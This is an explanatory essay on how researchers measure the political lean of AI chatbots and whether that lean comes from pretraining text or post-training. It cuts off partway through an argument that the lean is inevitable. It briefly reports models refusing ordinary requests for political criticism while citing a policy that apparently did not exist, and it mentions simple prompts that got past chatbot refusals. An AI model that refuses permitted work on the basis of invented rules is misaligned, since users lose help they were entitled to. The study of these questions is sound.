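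The models in that study are long out of date, but refusals remain a problem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the other chatbots' safeguards were easy to get around. A ranking based on such quizzes can therefore leave out the models that most consistently decline to take sides.

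### Ratings by people of both parties

Another approach is to ask readers to judge the slant of models' answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They showed pairs of these answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

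Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven, according to the Stanford business school article *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and those of Musk's xAI had the second strongest. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

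The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study, because Democrats had no partisan reason to say the answers leaned toward their own side. If only Republicans had seen a slant, their politics might have explained it. In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should end because human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and a reader of either party can notice that omission without disputing any fact.

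Perceived slant is different from inaccuracy, because readers may find a true statement biased when they dislike it, or accept a false compromise as neutral. Westwood and colleagues think this difference explains little of their result, since their topics were mostly trade-offs between values that facts alone cannot settle. But Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

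The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "sides", and respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. However, training a model mainly to do well on such ratings might make its answers vaguer, since careful-sounding language can please both sides without telling them much.

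Hall said in 2025 that surveys of this size were too expensive for companies to run regularly, and that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to substitute for the surveys. The published ratings therefore apply to models that their makers have since replaced. They also reflect what Americans consider neutral.

### Counting the arguments in free answers

A cheaper method is to let a model answer in its own words and then classify the arguments it uses. In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test of this kind, which asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

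GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The share of exclusively left-leaning answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Grok gave more exclusively right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning ones in 7%.

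Each model's percentages are based on 30 answers. If the questions were a random sample of political questions, GPT-5.5's 24 left-only answers would be consistent with a true rate between about 61% and 92%. Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. The test can distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini, but it cannot rank the models between them.

The Post's instructions to the models mattered even more than the number of questions. The system prompt limited each answer to 30 words and asked for language at a ninth-grade level. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, describes a replication that removed these conditions one after another. The replication also kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

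| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Word limit removed | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Whole system prompt removed | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

The replication got results similar to the Post's when it used the newspaper's instructions. Most of the fall for both models came from removing the system prompt, so that part doesn't depend on opinions about which questions were fair. Length was the main factor, since 30 words leave little room for two arguments. In the replication, the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" also seemed to have an effect, perhaps because the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, but those differences were within the margin of error.

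The Post's condition has some value because people do ask for short answers, and it shows which argument a model includes when it has room for only one. But it also made the test close to a forced choice, so the result doesn't measure how often a user who asks an open question will get only one side.

The choice of questions also affected the results. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and support for conquest counted as the right-leaning position. Most Republicans would reject that position, so a model that argued only against conquest was not taking the Democrats' side. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, and the scoring counted this as balance.

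The critic's measure also has a weakness, as a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, because a model could mention both sides every time and still always conclude in favour of the left. The replication partly addressed this by also scoring which side each answer preferred. On the questions that remained after the exclusions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, and 21.1% didn't treat right-leaning arguments substantively. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed some preference for the left, and all of those still gave right-leaning views serious consideration. On a separate measure of overall position, about two thirds of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left.

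Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored the answers, and the human author spot-checked the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels for which arguments an answer contained. Judging an answer's overall slant is harder, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that the AI judges it tested did not agree reliably on subjective properties. The finding that GPT-5.5 leans moderately left is plausible and fits the other evidence, but the exact percentages are less certain.

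A single score can also combine too many faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. This figure is a poor measure of political lean, because an answer with a wrong date or a poor source counts as a failure whichever party it helps.

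### Making a model choose a candidate

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms. It asked them whom to vote for in each race and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The question named the race but not the candidates, and the models could search the web. Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's report on the study gives the main result in its title, *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026).

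A Taiwanese news report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (Lin [林], 2026), gives the underlying counts. Convovo asked each model three times about each of 479 races, which produced 1,437 answers per model. GPT named a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers, of which 1,082 were Democrats. Grok named one in 1,038, of which 952 were Republicans. The headline percentages exclude refusals (313 for GPT and 375 for Grok). Across all answers, GPT named a Democrat about 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican about 66% of the time.

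Both models often went against local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Parikh told TechCrunch that Grok was more likely to switch parties when the Republican faced a scandal, such as sexual harassment claims.

It is tempting to read 97% as a measure of how strongly GPT prefers Democrats, but a forced choice doesn't measure strength. Suppose that a model gives "the Democrat" a probability of 0.55 and "the Republican" 0.45 in every race. The software that turns these probabilities into text has a setting called temperature, usually written T, which changes them as follows:

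new probability ∝ old probability^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely, and at zero the software always picks it.

| Temperature | How often the model names the Democrat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0 | 100% |

At a temperature of zero, the setting Röttger and colleagues used, a model always picks its most likely answer. A model that assigns a probability of 0.55 to one side therefore gets the same score of 100% as a model that assigns it 0.99, though only the second has a strong preference.

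GPT-6.1 Sol searched before answering, and a slight initial preference can grow during a search. Its 97% is therefore weaker evidence of a strong preference than it would be if the model had drawn its picks directly from its probabilities at a temperature of 1. GPT searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes didn't look up their opponents at all, which left it with little material for recommending the Republican. It also looked up positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to support an existing lean.

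OpenAI replied that the study had sent a prompt explicitly demanding a recommendation through the developer interface, or API, and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The API lets other companies' software send requests to a model without going through the chat app. Convovo itself had found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to answer the same question.

A study of actual users supports OpenAI on this point. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts in the last four days before the vote. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Each participant asked the questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved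 slightly towards the participant's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The results show how much personal history shifts ChatGPT's answers, but not which way the answers lean without it.

But OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether the underlying model has a preference. Parikh later used simple prompts to get past the refusal in the consumer apps, and the resulting recommendations largely matched the earlier picks. Other companies also build products on the developer interface, and these don't have to refuse as ChatGPT does. Parikh argues that a lean could matter more when a voter asks a less direct question, such as which issues are most important in a race.

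### Why Grok leaned left in June and Republican in October

The Post and Convovo tested different versions of Grok. The Post classified Grok's arguments about policies, while Convovo recorded which person it chose. A model can give a left-leaning argument about healthcare in one conversation and recommend a Republican in another, especially if it has just read a voter guide that endorses the Republican.

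A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results behind 39% of Grok's answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action behind 23%, and posts from X behind 41%. Grok's results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT's results drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT still chose a Democrat in 24 races, a Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Convovo then ran all 479 races without search, giving the candidates' names and parties. According to Lin, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" (the parameters fixed by training), while Grok's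 depends on what it searches for and finds.

Search is the best available explanation for the difference between the two Grok results. Without search, Grok showed no Republican preference, which is compatible with the leftward average in the Post's test. Still, a model that declines to choose may have a preference it doesn't reveal, and three choices of a Democrat are too few to establish a preference. The test without search also changed the question by naming the candidates, so search may not account for the whole difference.

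Grok does not always rely on conservative sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the election. Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote, and it used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. When it did rely on conservative sources, the demand to name one candidate may have led it to search for endorsements, which are more likely to come from partisan groups than from newspapers' news reports.

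Hidden instructions may also have affected Convovo's results. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove, which could have been political instructions or just directions for using the search tool. Grok's answers on individual topics may also differ from its average. In the Post's test, it gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position, and The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately adjusted its answers on that subject. To measure how much each factor contributes, a researcher would have to ask one version of Grok both the policy questions and the candidate questions, with the same wording each time, and change only whether search is on.

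## Does the lean come from the training text or from the later training?

Parikh concludes that GPT's preference for Democrats is "in the weights", but this doesn't show which stage of training put it there. Pretraining and post-training adjust the same parameters, and a finished model contains no record of which stage produced a given answer. The source matters to anyone who wants a model without a lean. Skipping post-training won't remove a lean that comes from the pretraining text, because the base model already has it. But if the lean comes from post-training, the base model will be mostly free of it.

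There is good evidence for both. Training text contains more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, and experiments show that changing the text can change a model's politics. But assistants usually lean further left than their base models, and the choice of post-training examples can shift their politics substantially.

### What the training text contains

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers have to study the few models whose makers publish it. Tanise Ceron and colleagues studied Olmo 3 and two older open-weight models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose models whose training sets don't overlap, so that a skew in all three could not come from shared data.

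The researchers drew random documents from each collection, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by American standards. "Neutral" covered both balanced political text and nonpolitical text. If only one model gave a document a political label, the researchers used that label.

| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
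|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's preference set | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

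Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The two post-training sets contain less political material than the web text, but the imbalance is much greater in them.

A sample of 473,837 documents from Dolma 3 had 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. A developer could make the counts equal by removing 7,936 left-leaning documents, which is about 1.7% of the sample but 44% of its left-leaning documents. This would produce a balanced model only if the labels are right, each document has the same influence whatever its length, and the documents on the two sides are about equally partisan.

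Even then, the two sides would cover different topics. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Deleting left-leaning documents at random would reduce the text about housing without adding any conservative arguments on the subject. Ceron and colleagues, who don't propose such a deletion, want developers to disclose what their data contain and doubt that anyone can make a model truly neutral.

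Labeling errors could make the measured imbalance too small or too large. On news articles that people had already rated, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. But the models labeled about 94% of the Dolma 3 sample neutral, and if they wrongly marked even 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

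As a second check, the researchers looked at which news sites the documents came from. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of the documents from 94 well-known American outlets came from left-leaning ones. The paper describes this check as independent of the classifier, but it counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as political, and 74 of the 94 outlets leaned left. It mainly confirms that large American news sites publish more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Among the rated articles, which came from the most-visited American news sites of 2019, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.83 to one, close to the ratio in Dolma 3. A web crawl could therefore pick up a skew of about this size without anyone at an AI company choosing it.

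### Do the answers follow the text?

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, including environmental protection, immigration limits, and law and order. For the text, a language model marked whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. The score for a collection was then:

stance = (support − oppose) ÷ (support + oppose)

A collection scores 1 if every document that takes a side on a policy supports it, and −1 if every one opposes it. The Pile had 1,061 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 313 against, for a score of 0.54. It had 1,140 in favour of tougher law and order and 1,568 against, for a score of −0.16.

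To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and averaged the answers on each issue into a score between −1 and 1. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the training text, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. Olmo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining text, and the later versions reached 0.93 to 0.96 with their own training sets. The researchers conclude that the match between data and answers is largely in place by the end of pretraining.

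This evidence is weaker than it appears. Each correlation rests on eight points, one per issue, so the figure of 0.88 for Falcon 2 is compatible with anything from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model leans, so halving all of a model's scores would not change its correlation with the text.

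A more serious problem is that the pretraining collections resemble one another so closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Olmo 3's answers would probably match The Pile, which it was not trained on, nearly as well as they match Dolma 3. The match therefore shows that models' answers roughly match the policy preferences of people writing online, but the people who write and rate post-training examples may share those preferences. Ceron and colleagues call their result "associative rather than causal".

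### Changing the text

To show that text causes a lean, researchers have to change the text and see how the model changes. In an early attempt, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on partisan news and social-media posts, and the models' answers moved towards the politics of the new text. Ceron and colleagues count this among several studies that slightly changed a model's lean.

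The best experiment so far concerns China rather than American parties. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news the government scripted for newspapers to print, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. Each model then got the same ordinary post-training in English.

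The researchers asked 144 questions about China and compared the retrained model's answers with those of a model that had not seen the scripted articles. After training on only 6,400 of these articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable of the two answers about the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

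This is direct evidence that text can cause a lean and that ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily remove it. All three sets moved the answers in the government's favour, but the scripted news moved them most, so the effect didn't come only from training on more Chinese text.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have on a commercial model. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the new articles made up much of its Chinese-language text about Chinese politics, and it was trained on them in one block at the end. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles the training of commercial models.

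They also found that a small share of a collection can be a large share of its documents on one subject. In a widely used open collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. The same reasoning applies to the 1.7% in Dolma 3, because most web pages are about subjects like recipes, football or software and have little effect on what a model writes about immigration.

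### Base models and their assistants

The main evidence for later training comes from comparing a base model with the assistant its maker built from it. The two have the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the later training or from how the test works on each.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs on imaginary disputes between countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names so that a habit of picking the first answer would cancel out. They kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave consistent answers to the two questions.

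They measured the preference in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means the model is equally likely to choose either country. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and a negative score means the model is more likely to choose the other country.

| Model and maker | Base model | Chat model | Change |
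|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4, Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The base version of Qwen 2.5 was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version had a log-odds score of +2.91, which means it favoured China by about 18 to 1 (e^2.91 ≈ 18). The score rose by 3.06 between the two versions, so the odds rose about 21-fold (e^3.06 ≈ 21). The 18-fold shift reported in the paper's abstract is the chat version's final odds, not the increase from the base version.

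The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, all moved against China. Post-training therefore moved the model towards its maker's side in six of the seven pairs, all except Yi. If the direction were random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Two of the base models are also hard to interpret. Mistral's put almost no probability on either permitted answer, and GLM's behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instructions.

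The result for Qwen held up in several further tests. It favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so it was not just repeating facts about China. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible removed only about half of the preference. But when the researchers had Qwen write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Its final choices then split almost evenly between China and the other country, so the instant answers overstate the preference a user would normally see.

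The paper's title also overstates the finding, because post-training uses data too, much of it written by machines. Bladon and Bent could not tell which step of post-training shifted Qwen or whether Alibaba intended the result. Disputes between countries don't map neatly onto left and right, so the result can't be applied directly to party politics.

Two other studies compared base models with assistants on domestic politics. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 political questionnaires to the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant's scores were more liberal by an average of 11% of the scale. Most of that difference came from one questionnaire, about sexism, on which the two versions were 95% of the scale apart. The base model strongly agreed with every hostile statement about women, while the assistant disagreed with them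 all. Without that questionnaire, the average difference drops to about 3%.

The base model's other answers don't form a political position either. It got the most liberal possible score on a Pew Research Center questionnaire and 68 out of 72 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. A person with both scores would be very unusual, but a base model that keeps repeating one kind of answer could easily get them.

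Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, got around this problem by using text that the models wrote freely as well as questionnaires. Three of the four measures used such text:

- whether the models used phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress
- whether their policy recommendations leaned left or right, as judged by another model
- how positively they wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists

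Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures, less strongly than the assistants did. On the fourth measure, a set of political orientation tests, the base models scored near the centre. Rozado suggests that base models often answer such tests incoherently, which would hide a mild lean. When Rozado combined the four measures, every base model scored as less biased than the least biased assistant.

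These results are the best available evidence that both stages contribute to the left-right lean. They don't show how much each contributes, because incoherent writing could also weaken the lean measured in a base model's free text. One of the measures may instead exaggerate the lean. Rozado points out that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance" and "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

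### How post-training can add a lean

Later training can shift a model's political lean most directly through the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models during post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change. Another model classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a Llama 3 base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 percentage points.

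Neither collection was meant to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think the first model became neutral by copying the ChatGPT of the time, which often gave neutral answers or refused. Developers who train on the outputs of another company's model can copy its political tendencies in the same way.

Olmo 3's fine-tuning set suggests how an aim unrelated to party politics could produce a skew. One common topic among its political examples has the keywords "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", along with "user", "request" and "assistant". These examples seem to teach the model to refuse offensive requests. If so, a developer who adds them to prevent abuse also adds text that a classifier, and perhaps a conservative reader, would label progressive.

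A model can also end up more one-sided than its examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They built 11 training sets, from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones in steps of 10%, and trained three base models on them. They then scored each model:

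agreement with Democrats = Democratic answers ÷ (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

The models' scores were consistently further from the middle than their training data would predict. A model that simply reflected a training set with 70% Democratic answers, for example, would score 0.7, but the actual scores were more extreme. This is partly because a model that always gives its most likely answer will give the majority answer every time. But the effect remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. It was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

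The lean also carried over, more weakly, to questions the training had not covered. About 86% of the political examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set lean left, so this kind of amplification could matter there. But the comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues trained only on political opinions, while fewer than 3% of Olmo 3's examples are political.

Liu and colleagues then used some of these models to teach smaller ones. The smaller models acquired their teachers' preferences even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. Language models now write many of the examples that developers use in post-training, so a lean could pass from one company's model to another's without anyone noticing anything political in the data.

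Raters can add a lean during preference training even when few of them feel strongly. A reward model usually turns their choices into scores with this formula:

chance that raters prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the answer that sounds more compassionate. The formula gives that answer a reward about 0.41 higher. The preference-training formula from the first section multiplies the reward by β, so a higher β pushes the model more strongly toward the preferred answer. With β at 10, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the compassionate answer over the other by about 58. (Bhatia and colleagues divide by β instead, so a β of 10 here is 0.1 in their version.)

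Neuman and colleagues suspect that something like this explains much of the lean. Raters follow guidelines, mostly from Western companies, that reward answers for avoiding harm and judgmental language. Psychologists associate an emphasis on care and fairness with liberals, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. The explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak because it comes from chatbots explaining their own answers.

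The political effect of preference training depends on whether the two answers in each pair take different positions. In direct tests, Bhatia and colleagues found that both answers in standard preference data usually take about the same position, so training on them generally has little political effect, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite positions, preference training could change the models' views substantially.

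*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same dependence for a different trait in Olmo's published checkpoints. Olmo 3.1's ordinary assistant showed no sign of preferring harmless options until preference training. A sibling model that reasons before answering went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. That model's preference data compared good reasoning with bad, and contained little about how an assistant should behave.

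Written rules affect a model through these same examples and ratings, so its behavior can differ from the rules. Under OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers, ChatGPT was supposed to argue for fossil fuels when asked, but it sometimes refused.

A lean from post-training can be fairly easy to remove, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues further trained 11 models whose leans ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. Fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers brought all of them back to the middle. Preference training on an even mixture left them close to where they started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.

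### How both can be right

The two main papers measure different things, so their apparently contradictory conclusions can both be true. Ceron and colleagues looked at whether a model's views on European policy issues rise and fall with those in its training text, and found that the political pattern is mostly in place by the end of pretraining. Bladon and Bent looked at how strongly a model takes one country's side when it has to answer with a single letter, and write that bias originates in post-training. The pattern could be present by the end of pretraining but still be weak at that point.

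A base model may also have a lean that the test doesn't reveal. When a document presents a puzzle about a dispute and ends with "Answer:", a base model may give A and B similar probabilities because both letters are common in that position. The same model might show a clear preference in a newspaper column about the same dispute. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might have made an existing preference visible, although they think the contrast in Qwen makes it more likely that post-training created the preference.

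The question often has no single answer because preference training multiplies the old odds between two answers by a factor that depends on their rewards, as in the formula from the first section. If the text alone would make a model favour a left-leaning answer by 1.77 to 1, the ratio in Dolma 3, and raters' preferences multiplied those odds by three, the trained model would favour that answer by about 5.3 to 1.

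| Text | Post-training | Odds for the left-leaning answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Neutral | 1.77 to 1 | 64% |
| Balanced | Skewed | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |

The numbers are invented, and document counts don't translate directly into odds, but they illustrate how fixing only one stage of training would reduce the lean without removing it. The example also simplifies post-training, because fine-tuning on enough examples can replace what the model learned from the training text.

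The most likely explanation for the left lean of American chatbots is that web text produces a mild lean and post-training strengthens it. Rozado's comparison and the greater skew in Olmo 3's post-training data both fit this explanation. How much each stage contributes could differ a great deal between companies, and outsiders can't measure it for GPT or Claude without the base models and the data. Developers' filtering choices may also affect the lean, though Ceron and colleagues found the same overall direction in heavily and lightly curated collections. None of this shows whether the lean is a mistake, since some of it could come from accurate text.

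A developer who leaves out assistant training to build an unfiltered base model would therefore probably weaken the lean but would not produce a neutral model.

### The language of the question

Another way to separate the causes is to ask the same model the same question in two languages. The parameters are identical, but a question in Chinese draws more heavily on what the model learned from Chinese text. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the answer more favourable to China's government without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, so Chinese answers aren't simply more positive about everything.

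The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues tested models in languages spoken mainly in one country, covering 37 countries. When a country had little press freedom, models tended to describe its government more favourably in the local language than in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little or were more critical in the local language. This would be expected if state-controlled news had shaped the text in those languages, but on its own it is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

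All seven base models in Bladon and Bent's study were at least slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.32 log-odds on average. The effect of language varied much more among the assistants. Switching from English to Chinese moved Mistral's assistant by 2.64 towards China, but moved Qwen's, which already favoured China strongly in English, by 0.99 away from it. This suggests that the training text creates a small, consistent difference between the languages, which each company's post-training can strengthen or reverse.

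The clearest reversal came from the assistant made by Mistral, a French company, which scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French. This was the only case in which a model favored France much more in its maker's language. The assistant also picked one of the two answers much more often in French than in English, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

A maker's location alone doesn't show whether a model's lean comes from the training text or from later training. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which compared how models from different regions rate political figures, notes that region affects a model's training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it falls under. YandexGPT, for example, has to operate under Russian rules, and because it supports only Russian and English, Russian text probably makes up more of its training data than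 of Claude's.

### Refusing to criticise rulers

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board asked the models for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Associated Press reported in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king or China's leader.

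The requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, so Australian law does not explain the models' behaviour. The Oversight Board did not determine the cause, which it says could be biases in the training data, the interaction of different methods of shaping a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, or a combination of these.

When the models gave an opinion at all, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that permit criticism than restrictive ones. One would expect the opposite if they had absorbed praise for the restrictive governments from state media. The models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but they usually cited the danger to the protester. This advice seems to reflect caution more than loyalty to those governments, and developers often train assistants to be cautious. The caution could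 also come from the training text, because news reports about protests in such countries often describe arrests.

The reasons the models gave for refusing don't settle the matter. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it could not produce material that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting the Thai king. In other refusals, models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote the flyer when the leader was Trump or King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed.

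## Can a model be both accurate and politically balanced?

If some of the left lean in American chatbots comes from accurate text, removing that part of the lean would make the models less truthful. This possible conflict matters because developers promise both accuracy and balance, and the US government now asks for both in the models it buys.

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that any model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that trying to remove the bias is a mistake.

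### Is a left lean inevitable?

The argument concerns alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. It has four steps:

1. Developers train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims carry values. In practice, "harmless" means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusionary content.
2. Research links such values to the left. Liberals score higher on average for openness and reflective thinking, while left-leaning governments tend to spend less on the military and do more to reduce inequality.
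3. "Honest" usually means following the best evidence or expert consensus. People who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines are more often on the far right.
4. A model that meets these aims will therefore lean left, and researchers who call the lean a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

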